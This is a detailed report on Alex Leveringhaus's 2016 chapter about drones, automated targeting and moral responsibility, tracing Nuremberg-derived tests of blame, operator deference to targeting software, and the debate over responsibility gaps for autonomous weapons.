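# Alex Leveringhaus's "Drones, Automated Targeting, and Moral Responsibility" (2016)

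## The chapter and the book it was written for

"Drones, Automated Targeting, and Moral Responsibility" is a chapter by the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus in Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio's *Drones and Responsibility* (2016), a collection of essays on remotely controlled weapons. Leveringhaus asks how far automation in such weapons changes the practice of blaming military personnel who break the laws of war, the rules on how armed forces may fight. He considers this question in the context of drones used for targeted killing in counterterrorism, where a state identifies particular people in advance as threats and kills them.

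According to the publisher's summary, Leveringhaus starts from three background considerations. Moral perception is knowledge of the morally relevant facts, such as whether the man on the screen is a fighter or a farmer. Moral choice is a real possibility of not carrying out a wrongful order. Automated targeting is the use of machines to find, sort, select or track targets, whether or not a human then approves the attack. Leveringhaus then turns to blame, using the Nuremberg trials as a historical guide, and to moral competence, the ability to understand and apply moral and legal rules. Training in law and ethics, even if rudimentary, is the key to this competence. Drone pilots and programmers know the relevant rules, including the one that forbids programming a drone to attack civilian areas. The discussion of programmers also covers the "warrior geek", international relations scholar Christopher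 Coker's term for a gifted young technician who never comes near the destruction. The summary closes with the martial virtues, such as physical courage, for which soldiers traditionally receive praise. This report relies on that summary for everything it attributes to the chapter, and takes the fuller arguments from Leveringhaus's related writings, which it identifies by name.

### Leveringhaus and the Delft project

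Leveringhaus trained in political theory at the London School of Economics, and his early research dealt with civil war, atrocities and humanitarian intervention. He came to weapons technology through a post at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, on a joint project between Oxford and Delft University of Technology. According to the profile *Alexander Leveringhaus* on Robohub, his task there was to find out how information technology in targeting systems affects the conduct of war, including the moral psychology of combatants.

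The project's full name was "Military Human Enhancement: Design for Responsibility and Combat Systems". "Enhancement" here meant software rather than drugs or implants. The Dutch research centre 4TU.Ethics and Technology explains in *Military Human Enhancement* that the researchers studied computer systems that help military personnel make targeting decisions, in particular a future generation of command systems that the Dutch navy and defence ministry were developing. The work ran from December 2011 to December 2014 with €518,186 of Dutch public research money. Its practical aim was to formulate design principles for combat systems that comply with law and morality, and its more philosophical aim was to establish whether the moral doctrines of war need rewriting now that soldiers think with the help of computers. The project description treats these systems as part of a soldier's "choice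 architecture", a term from behavioural economics for the way an arrangement of options steers the person choosing. If the software steers a soldier's choice, anyone who wants to blame the soldier has a reason to examine the software too.

Leveringhaus's collaborator in Delft was the engineer Tjerk de Greef. Their joint work already used the vocabulary of the 2016 chapter. *Tele-operated weapons systems* (2013) is subtitled "safeguarding moral perception and responsibility". In the same year they presented *Safeguarding moral perception and responsibility via a partnership approach* (2013) at a conference in Marseille on how people make decisions in real working conditions. Leveringhaus therefore treated moral perception as a design problem before he treated it as a question about blame. Engineers have to decide what a weapon shows its operator, who can act only on that information.

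The chapter appeared in 2016, the same year as Leveringhaus's book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*. He later moved to Manchester and then, in January 2018, to the University of Surrey. His Surrey profile, *Dr Alex Leveringhaus*, lists his main interest as ethical and theoretical problems of armed conflict, with an emphasis on new combat technologies.

### The collection

*Drones and Responsibility* grew out of a colloquium in Delft in spring 2014. This was almost certainly Delft University of Technology's *robowar responsibility workshop* (2014), which the book's two editors organised on 28 and 29 March. The poster lists De Greef and most of the later contributors as speakers, but not Leveringhaus, so his chapter may have reached the book another way.

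The book has an introduction and eleven chapters, in four parts of roughly fifty pages each. The legal part covers whom a court could convict when a drone strike amounts to a war crime, and how international law would have to change to make that possible. In the part on states, the contributors ask when a government may use drones, and what it owes to its own citizens and to the people it targets. The design part is about how to build the systems and divide the work between human and machine, and it includes de Greef's chapter on delegating tasks to machines. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio placed Leveringhaus's chapter ninth, at the start of the last part, which is on moral responsibility. That part ends with Nikil Mukerji's *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's case against "killer robots".

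Leveringhaus asks whether a particular person deserves blame, which is a narrower question than those in the other parts of the book and in one way prior to them. A court can fail to convict someone who plainly deserves blame because it lacks evidence or jurisdiction, and a state can pay compensation for a strike in which no individual did anything blameworthy.

In their introduction to *Drones and Responsibility*, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci describe two very different difficulties, one moral and one legal. They report Sparrow's view that a commanding officer cannot be held morally responsible for everything an autonomous machine does, because the officer's orders do not determine its actions. They also point to Chantal Meloni's chapter, which follows the court cases after two targeted killings: the United States' killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, a US citizen, in Yemen in 2011, and Israel's killing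 of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas leader, in Gaza in 2002. These cases show how hard it is to establish legal responsibility in a domestic court. Sparrow's difficulty arises only if the machine has a good deal of autonomy, whereas the legal difficulty arises even without it, since human beings chose the target in both of Meloni's cases.

### Drones and automated targeting

A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper sends images from its cameras and other sensors over a radio or satellite link to a crew who may be thousands of miles away. The crew watch the images and send commands back. In *Robo-Wars* (2014), a policy paper from the Oxford years, Leveringhaus and the lawyer Gilles Giacca break an attack into five steps: observe, analyse, decide, act, and assess the result. The operator of a remotely piloted drone controls the central steps, if not all of them. Leveringhaus and Giacca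 therefore hold that drones raise, in principle, no legal issues beyond those raised by ordinary military aircraft.

Targeted killing complicates that verdict. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy combatants who pose no threat at the time. Outside armed conflict, the stricter rules of law enforcement apply, and officials may kill only as a last resort to protect life. Al-Aulaqi's killing is a difficult case because the drone strike targeted one man in a country where the United States was not fighting a conventional war. Leveringhaus and Giacca ask whether the targets of the strikes in Yemen and Pakistan posed a direct threat at all, and if so, to whom. They do not settle the question, but the answer affects what one can blame a drone crew for. A strike that would be lawful in battle may be an unlawful killing elsewhere, even if the crew saw everything correctly and hit the person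 they intended to hit.

Automation can enter at any of the five steps. Software might sort hours of video and mark a few vehicles as suspicious, while a human still decides whether to fire. This is also automated targeting, but it is easy to overlook when the debate focuses on robots. Flying can be automated separately from targeting. The X-47B, an experimental American aircraft, could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot's help, but it carried no weapons.

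Military writers describe the operator's part by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting:

- **In the loop:** the operator makes the decision to use force, in real time. In the mid-2010s Israel's Iron Dome could pick out incoming rockets that were heading for populated areas, but a human had to approve the launch of an interceptor.
- **On the loop:** the weapon proceeds by itself while an operator stands by to override it. A warship's rapid-fire gun against incoming missiles would be a case, if an officer can stop it.
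- **Out of the loop:** once someone has programmed the mission and launched the weapon, no operator takes part.

The middle position gives the operator less control than it seems to. An anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon 30 kilometres away at 300 metres per second takes 100 seconds to arrive. The gun is the last resort, after decoys and interceptor missiles have failed, so the officer has only a fraction of that time to notice a mistake. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, a later essay on autonomous weapons, Leveringhaus (2022) grants that an operator may in reality have almost no power to override. A machine's hardware also doesn't determine its place on the list. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot with two machine guns, can identify and track targets up to 2.5 kilometres away. Leveringhaus and Giacca reported in 2014 that an operator controlled it remotely, but that it could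 potentially run without one.

An automated weapon and an autonomous one may both be out of the loop, and the literature is not clear about how they differ. As a rule of thumb, Leveringhaus's 2022 essay suggests that an autonomous system responds more flexibly to its surroundings, may learn from experience, and has more leeway in how it carries out its programming, which makes it less predictable. His example is a weapon programmed to find and destroy enemy tanks. Its programming confines it to tanks, but nobody can say in advance which tank it will attack, or where or when. The ship's gun is much easier to predict, because it stays with the ship and fires at fast objects that come towards it.

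His use of "autonomous" had shifted by then. Two years before the chapter, *Robo-Wars* counted as autonomous any weapon that could attack without an operator's help, including one that an operator could override. The 2022 essay reserves the word for out-of-the-loop weapons and distinguishes them from automated ones by their unpredictability. The later usage is better for questions of blame, because a person's responsibility depends heavily on what they could have foreseen.

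### The laws of war and two senses of responsibility

Three rules cover most of the ways a strike can break the laws of war. Necessity limits attacks to those that serve a legitimate military objective. Destroying Iraq's air defences in the 1991 Gulf War met this condition because it gave the attackers control of the air; shelling a graveyard would not meet it. Distinction requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, and to spare combatants who are wounded or want to surrender. This may be hard from the air, where, to use Leveringhaus and Giacca's examples, a child with a toy gun may look much like a soldier with a real one, and a wounded man lying on the ground may look much like a sniper.

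Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander considering a strike on a supply bridge near a school has to judge how much the bridge matters, how likely the strike is to hit the school, and how many casualties the gain would justify. Leveringhaus and Giacca doubt that anyone could turn this judgement into fixed quantities, such as 1.5 units for a civilian life and two for an enemy tank. Even if someone did, the tank would lose value as soon as the attackers gained ground on another front. A human operator can take that into account up to the moment of firing, but a judgement programmed into the weapon the day before may be out of date by the time of the attack.

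When a strike breaks one of these rules, people usually ask whose fault it was. They are asking about backward-looking responsibility, which means being open to blame or praise for something already done. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well in future. If a drone crew hits a wedding party because the display did not show the children in the courtyard, the engineers who maintain the display now have a duty to improve it, whether or not the crew deserves blame for the deaths.

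Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci draw the same contrast in their introduction when discussing value-sensitive design, an approach in which engineers build moral values into a technology from the start. Its supporters think ethics should focus more on what engineers and designers must do beforehand and less on blaming them after something goes wrong. Leveringhaus had worked along those lines at Delft, but the chapter is mainly about blame. The two concerns are easier to combine than the contrast suggests. For example, Leveringhaus and Giacca propose that designers consider fitting military robots with "black boxes" like those in airliners. Designers would have to install these before the weapon flew, and after a wrongful strike investigators could use the recording to find out what the machine had done and whom to hold responsible.

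## When a drone operator can be blamed for a wrongful strike

Suppose a drone operator fires on a car that is supposed to be carrying fighters, and kills a family. Leveringhaus's concepts of moral competence, moral perception and moral choice lead us to ask whether the operator understood the rules, could have known who was in the car, and could have refused to fire. It makes sense to ask in this order because someone who doesn't grasp that civilians are off limits won't know which facts to look for, and someone who lacks the facts has no reason to refuse. A "no" to any of these questions is a possible excuse, but how good an excuse depends on why the answer is no.

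### Understanding the rules

An operator with basic training in law and ethics will usually pass the test of moral competence, because no one needs a theory of just war to know that firing on a family car is wrong.

A soldier can know a rule and still break it. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe Alexander Blackman, a Royal Marine who shot dead a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his comrades he had broken the Geneva Convention. Blackman was competent in Leveringhaus's sense, so he can't plead ignorance of the rule. Soldiers who know the rule but no longer believe in it are a harder case. In a 2006 US Army survey, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines serving in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy argue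 that people who commit atrocities typically have an excuse, because military training and culture can badly damage their capacity for moral judgement.

Talbert and Wolfendale reject that conclusion in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*. They imagine a soldier whom propaganda has convinced, through no fault of his own, that he may torture prisoners. His victim can still reasonably see the torture as disregard for a human being's welfare, and they think this is enough to make blame appropriate. How the soldier acquired the belief doesn't change what his act expresses. If they are right, a lack of moral competence excuses much less than one might expect.

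Distance has little bearing on whether an operator knows the rules, but automation may affect how well the operator applies them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn of "moral deskilling", in which people who keep handing ethical judgements to software may gradually lose the ability to make them. They did not test this, but it suggests that an ethics course at the start of a career is weak evidence of competence ten years later if the operator has spent those years approving a machine's recommendations.

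### The tests from Nuremberg

In a joint article of 2015, Leveringhaus and de Greef trace moral perception and moral choice to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Before the trials, they write, a soldier accused of a crime could escape responsibility by proving that a superior had duly authorised the order. Afterwards the soldier also had to prove that the ordered action was morally and legally legitimate (the perception criterion) and that it was unavoidable (the choice criterion). They credit this reading to the philosopher Larry May, whose *Superior Orders, Duress, and Moral Perception* (2004) examines the pleas of following orders and of having had no reasonable choice together, and argues for a broader understanding of such defences.

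Taken literally, the perception criterion can't work as an excuse, since a soldier whose action was legitimate doesn't need one. Later in the article, Leveringhaus and de Greef restate it in two ways, requiring the soldier to prove that he could not have found out the morally relevant facts, or that he thought the order legitimate on the information he had. An operator who never looks at the second camera may meet only the latter requirement, because he may sincerely think a strike legitimate when he could easily have found out otherwise. "Could not have found out" is the better test of blame because it doesn't excuse carelessness.

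The legal texts are harsher on the soldier than this account suggests, and they cover less. Under article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, which governed the trial, superior orders did not free anyone from responsibility, and the judges could consider them only when setting the punishment. The idea of moral choice comes from the judgment. Defence lawyers had argued that most of the accused acted on Hitler's orders, and the judges replied that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". The United Nations' International Law Commission then made this a general rule. Under Principle IV of its *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* (1950), a person who acts on orders remains responsible "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The proviso was added late. The draft in the commission's *Formulation of the Principles of International Law* (1949) mentioned only a lighter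 punishment, and according to the *Summary record of the 76th meeting* (1950), the members agreed unanimously that they had modified the Nuremberg principles.

Leveringhaus and de Greef are looser than the law in three places:

- **Perception.** Neither article 8, nor the judges' test of moral choice, nor Principle IV contains a test of what the soldier could have known. The closest legal relative is the defence of mistake of fact. Talbert and Wolfendale cite the acquittal of Lothar Rendulic over the devastation of northern Norway. An American military tribunal held that he could honestly have believed in an urgent military necessity, given how conditions appeared to him at the time.
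- **Choice.** "Unavoidable" leaves open how much a soldier must risk in order to refuse. A later Nuremberg judgment, which the Mazal Library reproduces, gives an example: a soldier who kills someone he knows to be innocent can't excuse himself by saying that refusal would have meant a few days' confinement.
- **History.** The Nuremberg judges denied that the law had ever accepted orders as a defence for killing or torture in violation of the laws of war. The later judgment finds the principle of moral choice in the Prussian military code of 1845. The judges had a motive to make their rule look old, since critics could otherwise accuse them of inventing it after the fact, but the break with earlier law was less clean than Leveringhaus and de Greef imply.

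The perception test is stricter than international criminal law about mistakes of fact. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant if it means he lacked the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The legal scholar Adil Haque points out that even an unreasonable mistake can do this. A combatant who could have found out who was in the car but made little effort to do so may therefore escape conviction, even though he fails the perception test.

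### Knowing the facts from a distance

A remote operator has some advantages over a soldier on the ground, most obviously that nobody is shooting at the operator. Leveringhaus and de Greef contrast this with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where American soldiers feared that the villagers were disguised guerrillas and interpreted whatever they saw to fit that fear. Drones also carry more and better sensors than a fighter jet and can stay in the air longer, so a crew can wait until a street is empty. To the extent that these advantages are real, they make it easier to blame the operator, because someone who had hours of good footage has fewer excuses than a frightened infantryman.

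Too little stress dulls attention, and a drone's sensors can produce more data than one person can process. Software can filter it, but then the operator no longer knows what was left out. Leveringhaus and de Greef accept that an operator who hits the wrong target might plead that the technology prevented full awareness of the situation. They see this as a reason to design better systems.

Watching a target for a long time does not guarantee an accurate picture either. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children, after US officials had tracked a white Toyota Corolla through the city for eight hours. The air force's inspector general, Sami Said, attributed the error to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The people watching had plenty of time to correct their first assumption,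 but they made further assumptions based on it. To judge whether a crew could have known the facts, an investigator therefore has to consider what the footage showed and what the crew did to check it, as well as how long they watched.

### The power to refuse

By the Nuremberg standard, a drone operator almost always has a moral choice. The judges had coercion in mind. At the International Law Commission's *47th meeting* (1950), one member, el-Khoury, explained that in his country an order did not in itself remove responsibility, but an order from a chief with the power to enforce it might. An operator who refuses to fire may face discipline or a stalled career, but these are far less serious than a threat to life.

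Automation also limits choice by shortening the time available. Leveringhaus and de Greef give the example of an anti-ship missile that reaches a warship 100 seconds after coming over the horizon. It gets three kilometres closer for every ten seconds an officer spends checking. If identifying the missile took 40 seconds and using decoys and interceptor missiles took another 50 (both figures are invented), the missile would be three kilometres away, and the officer would have ten seconds to let the ship's automatic gun fire or stop it from firing.

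An officer with ten seconds to decide can still refuse a strike, but hardly has time to learn whether refusing is right. A short deadline is therefore mostly a problem of moral perception, though it can still be a good excuse. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes attacked an Iranian airliner, and some observers took the incident to suggest that automated systems can push commanders into deciding before they are ready.

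Drone crews engaged in targeted killing can rarely use this excuse. The naval officer's ship may sink if he or she waits too long, whereas a drone crew that waits may lose the target but is in no danger. Tight deadlines for drone operators usually result from how someone has organised the work. They also make the operator a less effective safeguard, since, as the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues, a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to fix a machine's error.

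### A hundred labelled vehicles

An invented case shows how the questions work together. Software labels 100 vehicles as military, but five of them are civilian. An operator has 30 seconds to approve or reject an attack on each vehicle. The operator approves all 100 and later claims in defense to have been misled by the screen.

Suppose that in three of the five mistaken cases the footage clearly shows children climbing into the vehicle, and that 30 seconds is enough to notice them. An operator who read the label and ignored the footage could have known the facts, so the plea fails. The other two vehicles are trucks of the same model as the army's and look no different in the footage. An operator who examined that footage properly has a good excuse. A lazy operator who didn't look at it is harder to judge. Looking would have changed nothing, so it seems wrong to blame the operator for those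 deaths in the same way as for the deaths in the other three vehicles. But the operator was equally careless in all five cases and is open to blame for that.

The operator's blame also depends on what they knew about the software. If their superiors had described it as practically infallible, relying on it was more reasonable, and part of the blame moves to the superiors. If the operator knew that about five labels in 100 were wrong, it was still reasonable to think that the label on any single vehicle was probably correct. But someone who approves the whole list on the labels alone must expect to destroy about five civilian vehicles. Having thought that each vehicle was military doesn't excuse the decision to approve the list that way. The operator could have rejected the doubtful cases, asked for more time or refused to work at that speed.

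The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If a 5 per cent chance of error always counted as doubt, the operator could not approve any strike without a further check.

### Do people defer to the machine?

An operator can plausibly plead that the screen misled them only if they relied on it. In August and September 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy to test how far people are influenced by labels that imitate the output of image-recognition software. The participants were trainee officers, 54 in the first round and 27 others in the second. Each played a gunner protecting colleagues by remote control from 500 metres away, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds.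 In every clip a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the participant decided whether to shoot. The researchers made 24 clips, of which eight had a correct label, eight an incorrect one and eight none. They darkened and blurred the footage for the second round.

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. In one breakdown for the clear footage, participants made the correct decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. In the blurred footage they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2 per cent, presumably by chance.

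The object in the person's hand mattered far more. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers estimate that the chance of a correct decision in clear footage was 94 per cent when the person held a rifle, but 32 per cent when they held an unusually shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. Most participants would therefore have shot the person with the camera. Participants trusted their own eyes over the software, often misjudged what they saw, and remained highly confident even when they were wrong.

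The result doesn't easily apply to the 100 vehicles. Half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, and many participants reported that they stopped trusting the software after catching its first mistake. An operator whose software is right 95 times in 100 has much less reason to distrust it. Some participants also found the clips slow, so they had little need for a shortcut.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how much people trust a machine's advice. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulated drone mission in which participants made a choice and then heard unreliable advice from a robot. Their choices were right about 70 per cent of the time before the advice and about 50 per cent after it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system.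 According to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, the personnel tended to distrust the machine's advice, especially when an attack threatened heavy collateral damage. A reader's comment below Schneier's post quotes the study on reports that many operators in the war in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. People may behave differently when researchers are watching. With evidence this mixed, nobody can assume that an operator deferred to the machine merely because it gave advice.

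### Detachment and "honest mistakes"

Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est doubt that one can reasonably hold remote operators responsible, even when the operator makes the final decision to fire. In a 2010 article they call such an operator a "cubicle warrior". They argue that a person is responsible only if they act freely and know what they are doing. In their view, fighting through a screen dehumanises the enemy, so the operator is no longer fully aware that the blips on it are people and does not meet the knowledge requirement. They expected the problem to grow, for example if armies replaced camera images with more abstract ones to spare operators stress. They also feared that operators would end up monitoring weapons instead of controlling them, because people who feel they have little control tend to go along with harmful decisions.

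Some of Royakkers and van Est's own evidence does not fit this picture well. They cite reports of exhaustion among drone crews and acknowledge that what operators see on the screen can affect them deeply. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* likewise stresses that operators watch the killing in real time through a powerful camera, and may judge it wrong by their own standards even when others consider it permissible. The argument also has a gap, because an operator may feel nothing about the figure on the screen and still know that it is a person. Royakkers and van Est say that the knowledge requirement covers what someone should know, so an operator who has stopped thinking about the people below could still be blamed.

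Talbert and Wolfendale treat indifference to the people on the screen as grounds for blame, whereas Royakkers and van Est think it undermines responsibility. The Pentagon's investigation called the Kabul strike an "honest mistake", but Talbert and Wolfendale think a mistake excuses the people who made it only if they took enough care to avoid it. They propose that the US military should show foreign civilians at least the care it would demand from an enemy whose attacks endangered American civilians. They also cite Neta Crawford's finding that civilian deaths rose and fell as the United States changed its rules and procedures, which suggests that many of these deaths were preventable. They conclude that few, if any, civilian deaths from American drone strikes are excusable as honest mistakes.

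This is a stronger case against the military as an institution than against the operator. Talbert and Wolfendale concede that drone pilots typically don't select targets or learn why they were chosen, and that a pilot may honestly and even reasonably believe a target to be military. They add that the military has often covered up civilian deaths, which makes it harder for crews to learn how often strikes go wrong. An operator who checked everything available under those conditions can have a good excuse even if the organisation has none. Talbert and Wolfendale do have one argument that applies directly to the individual, which is that someone who joins a force knowing that it will withhold morally relevant information risks deserving blame for joining. That argument blames the operator for a decision made perhaps years earlier rather than for firing, and it applies only to recruits who had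 good reason to expect such secrecy.

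## When programmers, designers and commanders can be blamed

If a weapon's operator has a good excuse for a wrongful strike, someone else may still be to blame, because other people built the weapon, chose to use it and set its mission. The programmer, who enters the mission instructions before launch, has the most in common with the operator and takes the operator's place if the weapon works with no human in the loop.

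### The warrior geek

Programmers know the rule against attacking civilian areas, so one who breaks it can't plead ignorance. But Leveringhaus also connects programmers with Coker's "warrior geek", who is insulated from the destruction. This insulation might mean that the programmer feels less or knows less than a soldier on the ground.

Feeling less about a killing does not excuse it. In his 2022 essay, Leveringhaus imagines Tim, who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, and Tam, who programs an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. He finds that they differ in their means but not morally. Soldiers were also insulated from the effects of their attacks before drones. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at given coordinates and never saw what they hit. A pilot who knowingly bombed a market from that height would have had no excuse, and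 neither does a programmer who knowingly targets one.

Programmers can more reasonably plead that they know less than an operator. A yard that was empty when the programmer set the mission on Monday may hold a market on Thursday. But a programmer usually has more time than an operator, can ask a colleague to check the work, and may be able to make the instructions expire after a few hours. Someone who neglects such precautions can't use their distance from the attack as an excuse.

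Blame is easy to assign when someone deliberately misuses a weapon. Carelessness is also a familiar ground for blame, as when a programmer swaps two digits in the coordinates of a barracks and skips the check. It is harder to judge a programmer who enters everything correctly, but whose weapon then destroys a farmer's tractor because its software misclassifies the tractor as a tank.

### The responsibility gap

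Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame in cases like the tractor. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn and adapt to their surroundings create a "responsibility gap", because no human can fully predict what they will do. One of his examples, which Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) repeat in *Lethal Military Robots*, is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images.

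Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asked whom we should try for the war crime. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. The laws of war require that someone be responsible for killings in war.
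2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to learn and so can't predict or control what it does.
3. The commander is not responsible. Commanders answer for what happens when subordinates follow orders, but not for what subordinates do against orders, and an autonomous weapon is more like a wayward subordinate than like an artillery shell.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. If engineers ever built a machine that could, its life would probably matter morally too, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war instead of a soldier.
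5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use weapons that will routinely kill in this way.

The argument depends on the machine having an intermediate degree of autonomy. The people in charge of a simple machine are responsible for what it does, while a fully autonomous agent is responsible for its own actions. Sparrow thinks many teenagers fall in between, because they are competent enough to relieve their parents of responsibility but not enough to bear all of it themselves.

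In a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find no one to blame. This is different from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where several people deserve blame and it is hard to work out how much each deserves. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates that problem with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights in the captain's cabin.

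### Leveringhaus's replies

Leveringhaus and de Greef answered in 2015 that even when a drone carries out a mission without human input, someone in the chain of command decided to deploy it and is responsible for that decision. Sparrow could accept this, because a commander may be responsible for launching the aircraft without being responsible for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, just as someone who lends a friend a car isn't automatically responsible if the friend crashes it.

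Someone who negligently decides to deploy a weapon can be blamed for the deaths that follow. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite Leveringhaus's 2016 chapter for the view that an operator must take adequate steps to learn the facts needed to assess "the risks arising from automation". An operator who fails to take those steps and relies on a technology that endangers innocent people may be negligent. This should apply even more strongly to commanders, who have more say over which weapons to use and are more likely to see the test results.

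By 2022 Leveringhaus had a fuller version of this argument. Programmers and their superiors can't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will do at a given moment, but they know it is likely to do something unforeseen, and that this may kill the wrong people. He asks how anyone can be sure that an autonomous submarine won't mistake a refugee boat for an enemy vessel, or that a robot won't "learn" that children are threats after one child throws a rock. He concludes that deploying such weapons is reckless, with few exceptions, such as in extremely remote areas. This is a good reply to Sparrow because it makes the weapon's unpredictability a reason to blame the people who used it.

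The other replies in the 2022 essay do less to identify anyone to blame. Leveringhaus points out that a gap in backward-looking responsibility leaves forward-looking responsibility intact, but a duty to supervise the weapon in future doesn't establish who is to blame for past deaths. He also mentions a tradition in which killing is permissible if the target is liable to attack, whether or not anyone is responsible for the killing. That doesn't help with civilians, who aren't liable. Finally, states can compensate victims' families, as the United States did after Robert Bales, a soldier, left his base without permission and faced charges of murdering seventeen Afghan civilians. The families of people killed by an autonomous weapon should get at least as much, but compensation would not settle whom to blame.

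Royakkers and Olsthoorn discuss another proposal, by Champagne and Tonkens, that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This guarantees that someone faces punishment, but that person may not deserve it, since an officer who took every reasonable precaution doesn't become blameworthy by volunteering.

### What a commander can foresee

The invented case of the 100 labelled vehicles applies to commanders too. Like the operator who approves the whole list, a commander who knows the software's error rate and sends an autonomous weapon against all 100 vehicles without checking them must expect about five of them to be civilian. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of destroying no civilian vehicle is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The weapon is therefore almost certain to hit some civilian vehicle, though the commander may truthfully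 say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the attack on one particular family's car.

A commander who foresees the deaths is not necessarily reckless, since Leveringhaus grants that imposing a risk can be reasonable. Whether it is reasonable largely depends on the alternatives. If a second reviewer could catch four of the five errors in an hour, a commander who skips the review to keep to a timetable is reckless. But if the vehicles are about to shell a town, waiting an hour may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

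Simpson and Müller offer a more general standard. They agree with Leveringhaus that Sparrow's gap doesn't arise for weapons. An adult who arms a child soldier is responsible for the killings that follow, even if the child is nearly competent, and they think the same of someone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot. But they find a different gap, in blame. Every engineered system can fail, and they call the reliability we are entitled to demand of a system its "tolerance level". If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, there may be nobody to blame, because making the bridge strong enough would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

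Public authorities would have to set and enforce the tolerance level for weapons, engineers would have to build weapons that meet it, and commanders would have to use them only under the specified conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, but nobody would be to blame. Someone might still owe compensation, as the maker of a useful drug may owe it to the few patients the drug harms.

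Simpson and Müller set two conditions for tolerating such deaths. The risk of unjust death that civilians face from a force with robots must be lower than from an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. Suppose human analysts would mislabel eight vehicles in 100 and software would mislabel five. The software looks better, but a commander who skips a feasible second review still fails the feasibility condition.

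The first condition also requires more than a lower error rate, because it concerns the total risk to civilians. If analysts approve 100 targets in a day and get eight wrong, while software approves 1,000 and gets 50 wrong, the software has the lower error rate but causes about six times as many wrongful attacks. Civilians are then worse off unless the faster campaign also shortens the war.

Leveringhaus's charge of recklessness therefore depends partly on how well the weapons perform. In 2022 he thought it unlikely that autonomous weapons would do better than humans with the technology of the time, but tests of newer weapons could give a different result. His other reason for the charge is that an armed machine can do far more damage than a single soldier, but that is an argument for a stricter tolerance level rather than for blaming everyone who deploys one.

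Two other chapters in *Drones and Responsibility* reach different conclusions. According to Royakkers and Olsthoorn's summary, Müller (2016) argues in *Autonomous killer robots are probably good news* that in civilian life we demand only due care, so rare killings for which nobody is responsible call for regulation but not necessarily a ban. Mukerji's *Autonomous Killer Drones* rejects Sparrow's argument but holds that only beings capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. Finding a commander to blame doesn't answer Mukerji's objection, because the machine has still made the choice.

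Leveringhaus's 2022 essay partly answers Mukerji's objection. Tam decides to kill enemy combatants, and the machine settles only which of them die. Similarly, a soldier who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions doesn't choose which of the people there to kill. This answer works as long as the machine kills only combatants. If it has to determine whether a man with a shovel is a combatant, much more is at stake than which legitimate targets happen to die, and the objection still has force.

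### Sharing the blame

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) thinks the responsibility gap looks less threatening when we consider how people act together. In one of his examples, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up images, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Miller holds each of them, including the analyst who only looked at the images, individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible for the man's death. He also assigns some responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew, or should have known, that an autonomous weapon could have unpredictable and terrible results.

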